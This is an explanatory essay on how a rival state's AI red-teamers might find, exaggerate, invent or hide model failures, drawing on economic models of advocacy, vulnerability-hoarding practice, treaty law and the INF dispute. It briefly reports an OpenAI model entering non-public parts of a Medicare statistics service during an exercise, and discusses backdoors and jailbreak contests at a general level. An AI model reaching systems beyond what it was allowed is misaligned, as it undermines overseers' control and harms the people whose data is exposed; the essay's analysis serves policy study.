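# Why a rival state's red-teamers might find, exaggerate or invent failures in AI models, and how to tell

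## What would rival-state red-teaming be, and what does a finding claim?

Red-teaming means attacking a system to find out how it fails. The name comes from military exercises in which one side, the red team, plays the enemy. In computer security, a red team tries to break into its client's network. In artificial intelligence, it tries to make a model do what the developer promised it would not do, such as giving working instructions for a nerve agent or reaching computers the developer had blocked it from accessing. Companies red-team their own models before release, and some also let outside firms or government institutes do it.

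In rival-state red-teaming, two states that distrust each other agree on limits for their AI systems, and each lets the other's experts attack its models to see whether the limits hold. No two rival states have announced such an arrangement. A rival's experts are useful because they want to find faults and so are likely to search hard for them, but they also decide what to report. They may exaggerate, presenting a real result as more frequent, more serious or more deliberate than the evidence shows. They may fabricate, reporting a failure that the model never had or that they caused themselves. Or they may withhold a real failure, perhaps to exploit it later.

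The host is the state whose model is being tested, together with the company that built it. The company has trade secrets and customers to protect and the government has a treaty to defend, but in a dispute they will usually stand together. The rival tester is the team of experts working for the competing state. When the host and the rival tester disagree, third parties (other governments, an international body or the public) have to judge between them. Third parties often cannot run the test themselves, so they depend heavily on what the tester hands over. A finding is the tester's report that a model failed, including what the tester says the failure means.

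### How much a tester can reach

With public access, a tester uses the model as any customer does, through an app, a website or a paid connection for programmers, with the company's filters on. The company can update the model at any time, so a failure the tester saw on Monday may be gone by Thursday without anyone having lied about it.

A private interface is a special account that the host sets up for the test. The host can promise to keep one version of the model unchanged, raise the usage limits, and switch off some safeguards so that the tester learns what the model can do without them. The host still runs the computers, so it has a log of every prompt and answer. The log can settle some later disputes if others trust the host not to have edited it. The host can also learn from the log how the rival attacks models, which the rival may prefer to keep secret.

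Testers have the deepest access when they hold a model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour. They can then run the model on their own machines, look inside it and retrain it. This allows the most thorough testing, but the host cannot watch it or take the weights back afterwards. Testers can also produce a failure that the original never had by altering the model.

Neither Washington nor Beijing looks ready to hand over that much. China's commerce and science ministries have proposed adding 23 AI-related technologies to the country's export-control list, citing the risk that the technology could escape control or spread improperly, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. and China Plan AI Incident Channel for Advanced Models* (2026). The US Commerce Department tightened China's access to advanced AI chips in the same week as the two leaders' November summit, according to AsiaOne's *Trump,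 Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). Some companies, many of them Chinese, publish their models' weights for anyone to download, so a rival can test those models without being invited. States already make claims about each other's AI on their own initiative, as with US government tests of Chinese models and a Chinese warning about Anthropic's coding tool Claude Code.

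### Why let a rival in at all

An agreement on AI safety is worth little if neither side believes the other's tests. OpenAI disclosed that during an internal training and evaluation exercise in June 2026, one of its models entered parts of an Australian Medicare statistics service that were not open to the public. The company reported no evidence that the model had reached individual patients' records, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). Most readers will probably accept that assurance, but with a treaty at stake, the US Treasury is much less likely to accept the same assurance from a Chinese laboratory, or Beijing from an American one.

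Allies already test each other's AI models in a limited way. In 2024 the American and British government AI safety institutes jointly tested a version of Anthropic's model Claude 3.5 Sonnet and published their findings. But Britain had nothing to gain from Claude doing badly, so we can learn little from the exercise about how a hostile tester would behave.

Much of the writing on verifying AI agreements is about computing hardware. Yonadav Shavit's well-known 2023 paper *What Does It Take to Catch a Chinchilla?* describes chips that save occasional snapshots of a model's weights during training, so that an inspector can later check whether the developer kept to the rules. The design is meant to catch a developer who cheats while keeping the developer's secrets from the inspector. The International Dialogues on AI Safety, a series of meetings between Chinese and Western scientists, came closer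 to model testing in Venice in September 2024, when participants called for research into ways for states to check developers' safety claims and named independent audits as one candidate method. This literature gives far more attention to developers with a motive to hide a failure than to testers with a motive to report one.

Ideas for the US and China are more modest. EconoTimes reported that Kyle Chan, a fellow at the Brookings Institution, suggested the two countries could begin with limited exchanges of non-sensitive technical information, but warned that distrust might hinder even that.

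### Where the United States and China stand

Chinese and American officials discussed AI alongside their trade consultations in September 2026, days before President Xi Jinping visited Washington, according to Xinhua's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026). *Before the first AI crisis* (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026), a commentary for the Institute for Security and Technology, observed that the summit closed without a formal AI agreement, and that there had only been an American announcement beforehand of a planned incident line. On 26 September both governments then announced that they would set up a channel for AI-related incidents and hold another dialogue on AI in November, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel* (2026).

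The United States and China described the dialogue differently. *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (Stan, 2026) reported that President Trump and Xi had agreed to speak of "super intelligence". The White House named the forum accordingly, while China's foreign ministry kept calling it the China-U.S. AI Dialogue. The difference over testing matters more. *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (The Straits Times, 2026) reported that the US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, said in New York on 10 November that the two governments would share testing methods and create a direct line for alerts. A fuller version of the story in ChinaTechNews (2026) quoted him as expecting the sides to "exchange best practices for evaluating and testing advanced models" before release. On that account, each government would share how it tests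 its own products. China's foreign ministry left even this out of its public summary, as EconoTimes pointed out, so it may have been only an American agenda item.

It is unclear whether the November dialogue took place as a separate session. A week after Bessent's speech, neither government had announced a date for it. Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November, and Bessent had said beforehand that their meeting would advance the dialogue. Afterwards he told CNBC that the leaders had agreed to keep humans involved in any military decision that uses AI. He mentioned no arrangement for assessing models in AsiaOne's report of that interview. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026), an aggregator's summary and so a weak source, gives no detail on the guardrails. *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026)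 reports that more than a week after the summit, neither government had explained how the military understanding would work.

Neither government has announced anything that would let one side test the other's models. Each would use the incident channel to report on its own models, and only after something had gone wrong. Gilad Abiri makes the point about timing in a Caixin opinion piece, *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026, roughly "What the US-China AI dialogue should discuss next"). He wants the next round to cover what developers must do before they release a powerful system, but thinks an idea that has become US policy stands in the way: Trump had said in September that he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve the American lead. Even if the two countries agreed on a common list of duties for developers, each would still be checking its own developers.

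### Five claims in one report

Suppose that two invented states, Northland and Southland, are testing each other's AI models. Each has promised by treaty that its companies' models will not help anyone attack a power grid. Southland's experts get a private interface to a Northland model, and after a month they report that it writes code that disables the protective relays in Southland's substations (the devices that cut the current when a line overloads). They say it does so one time in five, and that an attacker could use the code to black out a city. They also say that Northland trained the model to write such code and has therefore broken the treaty.

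That accusation contains five claims, about whether the failure exists, how often it occurs, how much harm it does, what caused it, and whether it breaches the agreement. Newspapers would report them as one, but each can be true while the next is false. A tester who has proved that the failure exists will be tempted to treat the other claims as proved too, and a host who has shown that the failure was not intentional will be tempted to say the whole report is wrong.

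The claim that a failure exists is the easiest to check. Southland hands over the exact prompt, the version of the model and the settings, and Northland or a neutral laboratory runs the prompt again. A prompt that anyone with access can rerun is checkable evidence, meaning evidence whose truth others can establish for themselves. Repeating the test on the same model and comparing results is replication. It can take many runs, since models choose their words partly at random. If the model really fails one time in five, ten reruns will all come out clean about 11 per cent of the time (0.8 multiplied by itself ten times), so ten clean reruns are a poor rebuttal. Thirty clean reruns would happen by chance roughly one time in 800. Someone also has to load the code onto a real relay on a workbench and see whether the relay switches off. All this is ordinary technical work, and Southland's motives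 hardly matter if the prompt also works for a neutral laboratory. Reruns can confirm a failure, but no number of clean runs shows that the model would refuse every other prompt.

The frequency claim can also be checked by counting, once everyone agrees on what to count. Southland ran its prompt 200 times and got the dangerous code 40 times, which is one in five. Allowing for chance, the true rate for that prompt is somewhere between about 15 and 26 per cent. How Southland found the prompt matters more. If the team had made 5,000 attempts with other wordings without getting the code, the model failed in 40 of 5,200 attempts, or under 1 per cent. It may almost never fail for Northland's ordinary customers, who have never typed anything of the kind. All of these rates can be accurate at once. A neutral laboratory could work them out from a full record of the attempts, but Southland (or Northland,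 in its logs) holds that record and might not want to publish it.

A claim about harm is a forecast. To black out a city with this code, an attacker would need to get inside a substation's network, find relays of the right make, and act faster than the operators trying to restore power. If the same code is easy to find elsewhere, the model has added little. Engineers can test some of these steps on a simulated grid, and they can compare how far volunteers get with and without the model. But nobody will try the attack on a real city, and Southland has good reasons not to show outsiders how its grid works. Honest experts could therefore reach very different estimates, and an expert with a motive to exaggerate could easily pick one at the alarming end of the range.

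The cause of a failure is harder still to establish, because different histories can leave a model with the same behaviour. Northland's engineers may have missed a gap in the safety training, or an outsider may have slipped bad examples into the training data. Northland may also have built a backdoor, a feature deliberately hidden in a system to give someone secret access or make it misbehave on a signal. Southland can look for a pattern. If the model gave up the code for Southland's relays one time in five and for Northland's own relays almost never, that would look suspicious. But Northland could answer that its company trained the model hardest on the grid that domestic law requires it to protect, and that nobody thought about foreign equipment, which would produce the same gap without malice. The evidence that would settle the question is in Northland's training records and its engineers'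 messages and memories. Northland would have to open these to a rival, and if they showed no wrongdoing, Southland could reply that a guilty host would have removed the evidence first.

Whether Northland has broken the treaty depends on the treaty's wording as much as on the model. If the treaty obliges each state to take reasonable steps against such failures, Northland could concede the first three claims and still be in compliance. If it forbids any such output, then probably every capable model, including Southland's, breaches it sooner or later, since a determined attacker can usually get something past the safeguards. Experiments can't settle which reading is correct, so either somebody must have the authority to interpret the agreement, or the two states must agree beforehand on what counts as a breach. The United States and China have not agreed on what counts as an incident even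 for their incident channel, and their public statements leave open which incidents either side must report. According to EconoTimes's summary of his article in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, Christopher LaRoche argued that without shared criteria one government could mistake a technical event for an attack.

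## Does a rival search harder, and does it report everything it finds?

Southland's experts spent a month getting relay-disabling code out of Northland's model. A friendly team might have stopped after a week. Economists have studied the general problem of a decision maker who depends on an adviser whose views differ from his own. *Opinions as Incentives* (Che and Kartik, 2009) showed that the more an adviser disagrees with the decision maker, the harder he looks for evidence and the more of it he withholds.

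### An adviser who disagrees

In their model, a decision maker has to pick a number and wants it to be as close as possible to an unknown true value. The adviser wants the same thing. They differ only in what they expect the true value to be, and each knows what the other expects. To apply this to the Northland dispute, let the number be a danger score. Zero means that the AI model is as risky as everyone assumed when they signed the treaty, and higher scores mean that it is worse. The decision maker is an international body that expects zero, and the adviser is Southland's team of experts, who expect 2.

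The adviser first chooses how much effort to put into an investigation. More effort makes success more likely, but all else equal he would rather put in less, and the decision maker can't see how much he chose. If the investigation succeeds, he privately sees a signal, which is the true value plus some random error. If it fails, he sees nothing. He then either shows the decision maker the signal or says he has none. He cannot alter a signal or make one up. The decision maker then picks her number.

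Because the signal contains error, a sensible person should move their estimate only part of the way toward it. Che and Kartik write ρ for the weight it deserves, which is close to 1 for precise evidence and close to 0 for poor evidence. Suppose ρ is one half and Southland's test gives a reading of 6. The treaty body's estimate moves from 0 to 3 and the Southland experts' estimate moves from 2 to 4, so the gap between them shrinks from 2 to 1. In general, evidence shrinks a disagreement of size μ to (1 − ρ)μ.

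This gives the adviser a reason to work, which Che and Kartik call the persuasion motive. Southland's experts think the true score is about 2, so they expect the test to move the treaty body's estimate from 0 to about 1. In the model, the harm from a wrong score grows with the square of the error, so narrowing the gap from 2 to 1 is worth 4 − 1 = 3 to them. The information itself is worth another 0.5 to any adviser if the initial uncertainty and the test error each have a variance of 1. A successful search is therefore worth 3.5 to Southland's experts and 0.5 to an ally who agreed with the treaty body from the start. The same amount of searching is equally hard for both, so Southland's experts work harder.

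Those figures assume that everyone sees the test result. If only Southland's experts see it, the treaty body knows that they might be withholding a result that favours Northland, so it lowers its score when they report nothing. If it believes that their searches succeed five times in six, the score falls from 0 to about −0.5. Experts who think the true score is 2 see that as a worse mistake than a score of 0, so they search harder to avoid having nothing to report. Che and Kartik call this the motive to avoid prejudice. With these numbers, it adds at least 2.25 to the value of a successful search.

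The treaty body is right to be suspicious. Suppose the test reads −3, which suggests that the model is much safer than anyone thought. If the experts disclosed this, the treaty body would settle on a score of −1.5. The experts themselves now think the right score is −0.5, which is the score the treaty body will settle on if they say nothing, so they withhold the result. If the test reads −8, the experts think the right score is −3. They disclose the result, even though it helps Northland, because the treaty body will then settle on −4, which is closer to −3 than −0.5 is. With these numbers, the experts withhold readings between −5 and −1 and disclose the rest.

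The two sides would also disagree, perhaps sincerely, about how often this happens. The treaty body, which expects a score of zero, would think that about a quarter of successful searches end in a buried result. Southland's experts expect the model to look dangerous, so they would estimate about one in sixty.

Che and Kartik prove that a decision maker does better with an adviser who disagrees slightly than with one who fully agrees. If both advisers worked equally hard, the like-minded one would be better, because that adviser hides nothing. But the one who disagrees slightly works noticeably harder and hides very little evidence. The proof covers only small differences of opinion, though, and rival governments are likely to have large ones.

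### Zealots and skeptics

A rival government may also want Northland to look bad, whatever it believes about the model. Che and Kartik treat this as a difference in preferences, where the adviser expects the same true value as the decision maker but wants the number to come out higher than the truth. He hides evidence just as the disagreeing adviser does, but he has no persuasion motive, because he does not expect the evidence to move the decision maker his way. He works no harder than an ally if everyone can see the result, and somewhat harder if only he can see it, to avoid the decision maker's suspicion. In a numerical example in the paper, the decision maker was worse off with this adviser than with an ally when their preferences differed slightly, and could be better off only when they differed a lot.

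Belief and preference reinforce each other when they point the same way. Che and Kartik call an adviser a zealot if he wants a high number and also expects the evidence to support one. A skeptic wants a high number but doubts that the evidence will support it. Their formula for the value of a successful search, when everyone sees the result, has three parts. The gain from reduced uncertainty is 0.5 in the Southland example. The persuasion gain is (2ρ − ρ²)μ². The last part is 2ρbμ, where b is how far above the truth the adviser would like the number to be. With ρ still at one half, the formula gives these values:

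| Adviser | Score he expects | How far above the truth he wants it | Value of a successful search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Like-minded ally | 0 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Disagrees, no bias | 2 | 0 | 3.5 |
| Biased, no disagreement | 0 | 2 | 0.5 |
| Zealot | 2 | 2 | 7.5 |
| Skeptic | −2 | 2 | −0.5 |

The skeptic would rather not find out, because he thinks the true score is −2 and wants the treaty body to choose 0, which it will do if nobody brings it any evidence.

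A rival state is probably most like the zealot. Its officials tend to believe the other side's AI is dangerous or that the other side cheats, and they gain when the rest of the world believes it too. But a government might privately think its rival's models are well guarded and still want the world to condemn them. That government would be a skeptic, with little reason to pay for an honest search.

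The zealot still wants the score to rise and fall with the real danger, only 2 points higher throughout. Some governments would want the highest possible score regardless of the facts. They would hide the reading of −8 as well, so the model probably understates how much a hostile state would hide.

The model also assumes that the adviser cannot fabricate evidence. Che and Kartik suggest that penalties for fraud might deter it, or that the decision maker might be able to check evidence easily. Easy checking is a fair assumption for a prompt that a neutral laboratory can rerun, but a poor one for Southland's claim that Northland trained its model to write the code. They also sketch an extension in which the adviser can alter his evidence at a cost, and more precise evidence is harder to alter. An adviser who disagrees more with the decision maker then alters his evidence more, she discounts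 it, and he responds by collecting more precise evidence.

Che and Kartik also warn that an adviser with extreme views does less work if he expects the decision maker to ignore him because she tends to ignore evidence that clashes with her own view. Similarly, if other governments dismissed whatever Beijing reported about American models, Chinese testers would have less reason to look for solid evidence of failures.

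The paper has little data to support this. Che and Kartik mention a simple regression in which the US Supreme Court's majority opinions tended to be longer when more judges dissented. They read this as a sign that disagreement makes judges work harder, but the opinions may have been longer only because there were more objections to answer.

### Why the tester should not also be the judge

Southland might ask for the power to declare a breach itself, on the grounds that its experts know the most about the failure. Philippe Aghion and Jean Tirole argued in 1997 that giving an agent authority makes him more eager to gather information, because he can act on it. Che and Kartik found an opposing effect. An adviser who makes the decision himself has less reason to search, because he has nobody to persuade and no suspicion to avoid. If he finds nothing, he can act on what he already believed.

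In the Southland example, the power to set the score would cut the value of a successful search from 3.5 to 0.5, because only the gain from better information would be left. For a zealot, the value would fall from 7.5 to 0.5. Che and Kartik prove that when both sides can search and everyone sees the results, the decision maker is better off keeping the decision, however large the disagreement. This also holds if the adviser differs only in preferences, because handing him the decision then leaves his effort unchanged but lets him decide in his own favour.

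In a treaty, this would mean that Southland has to bring its prompts and counts to someone who could turn it down. There may be no such person, because governments don't readily accept a foreign judge on security, and either side could leave the agreement over its own suspicions. The model can still apply, because Che and Kartik allow the decision maker to be an audience, such as the general public, that only decides what to believe. Southland's experts would have a reason to work as long as their government cared what other countries thought.

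### Setting two investigators against each other

Northland would send out its own experts to answer Southland's report, so that report would not be the only evidence. *Advocates* (Dewatripont and Tirole, 1999) argues that two investigators with opposite goals can gather more information than one neutral investigator. *Sequential Advocacy* (Beniers, Dur and Swank, 2003) restates the argument and builds on it.

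The argument depends on how investigators are rewarded. The decision maker cannot verify how hard they worked or write a contract around the quality of their evidence, so their reward can only depend on the final decision. Suppose the treaty body can condemn Northland, relax the restrictions on it, or leave things as they are, and hires one neutral inspector to look for evidence on both sides. If she finds evidence both for and against Northland, it cancels out and the decision is the same as if she had found nothing. Once she has found evidence against Northland, searching further can only lose her the reward, so she stops. The treaty body could also reward her when it leaves things as they are, but she could earn that reward without doing any work.

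Using two investigators solves this problem. One is rewarded only if the treaty body condemns Northland, and the other only if it relaxes the restrictions, so each has a reason to search thoroughly for evidence that supports her side. This is expensive, because an investigator is rewarded only when she finds evidence and her opponent does not. If each has an even chance of finding evidence, the reward has to be four times the cost of the search.

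Beniers and his colleagues study how the investigators search over time. If both search at once and one quickly finds something, the other can at best bring the decision back to where it started, which earns her nothing, so she gives up. The decision maker can add a reward for leaving things unchanged, but then overpays. Letting them take turns costs less, because the second investigator knows what she has to answer and the decision maker can set her reward to match. But the decision is then slower or based on less information. A treaty under which Southland tests first and Northland then replies would already have this order.

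Rival states would have these rewards without anyone designing them, because Southland gains if the verdict goes against Northland, and Northland gains if it does not. *Partisan Advocates*, a later paper in the *Bulletin of Economic Research*, extends the theory to rewards that depend on the evidence itself, and according to its abstract, partisan investigators still cost less than impartial ones. The weak point is that Beniers and his colleagues assume investigators can neither forge nor hide evidence, whereas Southland could do either. The contest may also be uneven, since Northland holds the logs and training records and Southland sees only what Northland allows.

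### Prizes for breaking AI models

No one has run an experiment comparing hostile and friendly governments as testers. The closest evidence on whether testers find more failures when the stakes are higher comes from public contests in which companies or researchers pay people to make AI models break their rules.

*Ignore This Title and HackAPrompt*, by Sander Schulhoff and colleagues, describes HackAPrompt, a 2023 contest in which about 2,800 people sent more than 600,000 attack prompts to three language models. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025), by Andy Zou and colleagues, reports a larger contest against 22 AI agents (models that can take actions such as sending messages or moving money). Participants made 1.8 million attempts, and more than 60,000 (about one in thirty) got an agent to break its rules. These rates are weak evidence about the models of late 2026, but they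 suggest how many failures a motivated crowd can find.

Anthropic's tests of a filter for its Claude models came closer to a comparison. The company first offered selected outsiders up to $15,000 for a single method that would get past an early version of the filter on a whole list of forbidden questions. Over two months, 183 people spent an estimated 3,000 hours or more trying, and none succeeded. In February 2025 Anthropic opened a newer version to anyone for about a week, adding prizes of up to $20,000 after the first two days. Of 339 participants, four got through all eight levels of the test, and one of them did it with a single general method.

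The prize money may not explain the difference between the two tests, because the filter and the contestants also changed. None of these contests had a comparison group that attacked the same model without prize money, so nobody knows how many failures people found because of the money. Most contestants were strangers who each tried their own ideas, so a government laboratory with a dozen salaried experts might find fewer failures even if it cared more.

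Contestants who break a model also have good reason to tell the organisers, because that is how they get paid, but the organisers may be less open. China's 2024 Matrix Cup, a contest for finding flaws in ordinary software, had a prize pool of $2.75 million, nearly twice that of the Canadian contest Pwn2Own, according to Recorded Future's *China's Zero-Day Pipeline*. The Matrix Cup released few or no details of the winners' findings.

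### Flaws that are worth more as secrets

Che and Kartik's adviser hides evidence that would help the other side. An intelligence service may also hide evidence that would hurt the other side, because the worst failures would often be the most useful to keep secret. Suppose Northland's ministries use the model to sort their mail, and Southland's experts discover a phrase that makes it forward the mail to strangers. Reporting this would win Southland an argument, but Northland's company would fix the flaw within days. If the experts tell only their own spies, Southland can read Northland's mail until somebody notices.

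Governments have faced this choice for years with ordinary software. China publishes known vulnerabilities, which are flaws in a program that an attacker can exploit, in a national database. In November 2017, Recorded Future's *China's Ministry of State Security Likely Influences National Network Vulnerability Publications* argued that the ministry, China's main civilian intelligence agency, runs the database. Recorded Future is an American company that sells intelligence about hackers.

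Recorded Future compared the Chinese database with its American counterpart for 17,940 flaws that became public between September 2015 and September 2017. The Chinese database was usually faster, taking 13 days on average against 33. But in 268 cases the American one published within six days and the Chinese one took more than 28. About 43 per cent of these late entries were high-severity flaws, compared with about a third of all entries. One of them, a flaw in Microsoft Office, appeared 57 days after its disclosure. During that time hackers with suspected Chinese links were using it against analysts at Russian and Central Asian financial firms. The company concluded that the ministry was probably holding back dangerous flaws while it worked out whether it could use them.

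Part of the evidence is weaker than it looks. Recorded Future took 32 flaws that malware linked to Chinese hacking groups had exploited, and found that the American database had published 31 of them first, which it considered almost impossible by chance. But the Chinese database had published 30 of the 32 within six days, which left little time to keep them secret. The company also checked 13 flaws used by the Equation Group, a hacking group that researchers link to the US National Security Agency, and the American database had published 11 of them first. The American database may simply be quick to publish the kind of flaw that spies want.

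Recorded Future's follow-up, *China Altered Public Vulnerability Data to Conceal MSS Influence*, reported in 2018 that the Chinese database had since backdated 267 of the 268 late entries, by 57 days on average, and 72 of 75 newer ones. The company also checked some entries that had not been late and found no changes. The backdating shows that someone went through the database to remove the signs of delay. It doesn't prove that spies had used the flaws, because officials embarrassed by slow work might have changed the dates too.

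A new Chinese rule brought in more reports from September 2021. Companies must report any flaw in their products to the industry ministry within two days, according to a law firm's summary, *Brief Review of Provisions on Administration of Security Vulnerabilities in Network Products* (Duan and Xie, 2021). Sources differ on whether people who find flaws in someone else's product must report them too. *China's Cyber Capabilities* (U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, 2022) describes a duty on researchers as well as companies, but Duan and Xie list such reporting among the things the state encourages. In practice the state may expect it anyway. In 2021 Chinese regulators suspended a partnership with Alibaba's cloud business after it failed to tell them about a flaw in Log4j, widely used free software that Alibaba had not written.

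In *Sleight of hand*, Cary and Del Rosso (2023) found that the industry ministry shares the reports with China's national computer emergency team, whose partners include a regional office of the Ministry of State Security. Separately, 151 security companies supply the security ministry with at least 1,955 flaws a year, of which at least 141 are critical. Cary and Del Rosso infer from public documents that the security ministry almost certainly assesses these flaws for use in attacks.

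Western companies have drawn similar conclusions from opposite trends. Microsoft said in a 2022 report, cited by Cary and Del Rosso, that Chinese groups were using more zero-days, probably because of the new rule. In *China's Zero-Day Pipeline*, Recorded Future counted twelve in 2023 and five in 2024, and took the fall as a sign that China was saving them up. It acknowledges that some of the fall may be due to undetected attacks. Both companies could be right, but if a rise and a fall both count as evidence of hoarding, neither is strong evidence.

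Duan and Xie's summary does not mention AI models, and it is unclear whether Chinese regulators would treat a failure in one as a software flaw. If they did, the rule would hinder rival testing. It forbids people who find flaws from exaggerating the danger, which would suit the host, and from giving unpublished flaws to anyone abroad except the product's maker. Chinese experts could then send a prompt that broke an American model to the company that made it, but not to a neutral laboratory in Geneva that wanted to rerun it.

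The United States also keeps some flaws secret. Under the *Vulnerabilities Equities Policy and Process for the United States Government* (2017), the government discloses the flaws it discovers unless it has an overriding interest in using them. According to a White House post from the same month, it can either tell the maker, so that the maker can fix the flaw, or temporarily keep the flaw for national security or law enforcement. The policy covers unknown flaws in "information systems and technologies", which might include a weakness in a Chinese AI model. American testers who found one might then have to wait while other agencies decided whether to tell China.

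American policy starts from disclosure, and Recorded Future also says the process generally favours it, while the Chinese rule requires reports to go to the state first. That difference would only partly reassure a suspicious host. *Comparing the American and Chinese Zero-Day Pipelines* (Uren, 2025) summarises an Atlantic Council report that urged the United States to strengthen its own supply of usable flaws if it wants to stay competitive.

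A secret flaw in an AI model may not stay useful for long. Cary and Del Rosso compare software flaws to raspberries, which spoil quickly, because old flaws stop working when makers update their products. A new version of an AI model may likewise fix a flaw that nobody at the company knew about. Keeping a flaw secret is also risky. If Southland hid the relay failure, anyone else who stumbled on the prompt could use it against Southland's own substations.

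Whether Southland's experts could hide a failure also depends on their kind of access. If they found it through a private interface, it would be in Northland's log, and they could keep it secret only if nobody read the log closely. If they had the weights, they could pass the failure to their intelligence service and tell Northland they had found nothing.

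## What does a rival gain by overstating a failure?

Southland's spies may want its experts to keep quiet about a failure in Northland's model, while its foreign ministry may want them to claim more than they found. Southland could report its 40 successes in 200 runs, leave out the 5,000 failed attempts with other wordings, and claim that Northland planned the failure. That might embarrass Northland in public, win concessions from it, or give Southland an excuse to break or leave the treaty.

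### Publicity before anyone can check

A rival benefits from propaganda the day it is published. Southland's ministry can announce on Monday that a Northland company trained its AI to black out foreign cities. Northland then needs days to find the right version of the model, run the prompt and agree on a statement, and a neutral laboratory may need weeks to check the claim. By that time a third country may already have decided against buying Northland's AI, and many people who saw the first story will never see the correction. China has made public accusations about Nvidia's chips and Anthropic's Claude Code, and accusations like these can lose a company customers.

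The most useful accusation for a rival is easy to repeat and slow to refute. The claim that Northland planned the failure is more useful than a failure rate, which a laboratory can check by counting the failures again.

But the propaganda may sway few people. People who trust Southland probably think badly of Northland already, and people who distrust Southland will ignore the announcement. That leaves the undecided, including neutral governments, who are the most likely to ask for the prompt. The story could also backfire if the public concludes that all powerful AI, including Southland's, is dangerous.

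### Pressure in negotiations

Suppose Southland makes the same inflated claim in a closed meeting and offers to drop it in exchange for a concession, such as longer access to the model. Northland can quickly run the prompt itself, and if its own count is far below Southland's, the claim gives it no reason to agree.

The bluff works better where Northland can't check Southland's claim. Southland might refuse to hand over the prompt, or describe damage to its own grid that no outsider can measure. But a negotiator who hears a claim without evidence will probably assume it is a bluff.

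Southland can still threaten to publish a claim that Northland knows is false. If a public accusation would do 8 units of damage to Northland's company, and a rebuttal would undo that damage half the time, Northland should be willing to concede up to 4 units to avoid the accusation. The pressure comes from the audience that can't run the model. It is weaker if Northland expects Southland to publish anyway or to repeat the threat next year.

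### An excuse to stop complying

A government that wants to escape a treaty has to convince people of less than it would for either of the other gains. It only needs enough of them to think that Northland might be guilty. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025), a report on how states could check each other's compliance, points out that states may not limit their own AI if they can't trust others to do the same. If that doubt is a good reason not to sign a treaty, it also looks like a reasonable one for leaving.

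A state needs more than doubt to end or suspend a treaty over another state's breach. The general rules are in the *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties*, which took effect in 1980. The United States has signed but never ratified it, although many of its rules bind all states as customary law, which grows out of what states consistently do and accept as binding. Under Article 60, when one party to a treaty between two states commits a material breach, the other may invoke it as a ground for ending the treaty or suspending all or part of it. A material breach is either a repudiation of the treaty that the Convention does not permit or, in the text reproduced by AALCO, an Asian-African organisation for legal consultation, "the violation of a provision essential to the accomplishment of the object or purpose".

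That definition depends on how important the broken provision is, and it sets no minimum severity for the violation. If the treaty's whole purpose is to keep AI from helping anyone attack a power grid, Southland could argue that even a rare failure violates an essential provision. It would then gain little legally by inflating the failure rate. It would gain more by overstating the case that the failure was a violation at all, for instance by alleging intent.

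Article 65 also requires the state to notify the other party of its claim, the step it proposes to take and its reasons, and then normally to wait at least three months. If the other party objects, the two must seek a peaceful settlement. A state that has never complained before may still give notice when it is accused, so it can lawfully reply with a breach claim of its own.

The leading judgment is the International Court of Justice's *Case Concerning the Gabčíkovo-Nagymaros Project* (1997). Hungary and Czechoslovakia agreed in 1977 to build a system of dams on the Danube. Hungary stopped work in 1989, citing environmental dangers, and Czechoslovakia began building a substitute on its own territory. In May 1992 Hungary gave six days' notice that it was ending the treaty, arguing partly that the substitute was a material breach.

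The International Court of Justice ruled against Hungary, finding that both states had broken the treaty but that it was still in force. Czechoslovakia broke it only when it diverted the river in October 1992, not when it built the substitute, so Hungary's notice of termination came too early. Hungary had also damaged its own right to terminate by breaking the treaty first. The court rejected Hungary's plea of necessity because a state has to establish the danger at the time it acts, and fear of a possible danger is not enough.

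Under this judgment, Southland would have to show that Northland had already broken the treaty when Southland gave notice, and Southland's own conduct would count against it. But the court could decide the case only because Hungary and Slovakia, Czechoslovakia's successor, had jointly asked it to, and rival powers are unlikely to do that over AI. Many arms treaties also let a party withdraw for its own reasons, so the accusation matters mainly to allies and voters, who don't require the proof a court would.

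### How the INF Treaty ended

The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987 banned American and Soviet land-based missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres, but allowed the same missiles on ships and aircraft. In July 2014 the United States accused Russia of testing a banned cruise missile, without naming the missile or publishing its evidence. The fullest account is the US Congressional Research Service's *Russian Compliance with the Intermediate Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty*.

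American officials did not publicly identify the missile, the 9M729, until late 2017. A year later the Director of National Intelligence, Daniel Coats, explained how Russia had disguised it. Russia had first flown the missile well over 500 kilometres from a fixed launcher, which is legal when testing a weapon meant for ships or aircraft. It had then flown the same missile less than 500 kilometres from a mobile launcher. Together the tests gave Russia a mobile land-based missile with a banned range. Russia did not at first admit that the missile existed, but now said that it could fly less than 480 kilometres.

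The secrecy hurt the American case. Outside analysts were wrong for years about which missile was involved. One Russian expert told The Moscow Times (2017) that reports of missile units stationed at a test site were hard to believe. *Russian and US policies on the INF Treaty endanger arms control*, published in 2018 by the Stockholm peace research institute SIPRI, still questioned whether the violation was as clear-cut as the United States suggested. In October 2018, NATO's secretary general called a violation only the "most plausible assessment", and the allies did not fully endorse the charge until that December.

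Russia had answered in the summer of 2014 with three charges of its own. The first was that the United States tested its missile defences against target rockets that resembled banned missiles. One target, the Hera, used engines from retired long-range missiles and flew about 1,000 kilometres. The Congressional Research Service replied that the treaty allowed old rocket stages for research and banned only missiles tested or deployed to deliver weapons, which the targets never were. In Arms Control Wonk's *Russia Claims U.S. INF Violations* (2014), Thomas Moore, a former Senate staff member, asked why Russia, if such targets worried it so much, had accepted converted launch silos for them when it negotiated a later nuclear treaty, New START.

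The charge about armed drones had a little more basis. The treaty defined a cruise missile as an unmanned, self-propelled vehicle that uses aerodynamic lift for most of its flight, and read literally, that could cover a drone. American officials answered that a drone returns and flies again. Moore also noted that Russia had not named any type of drone or alleged that one had been tested as a banned weapon.

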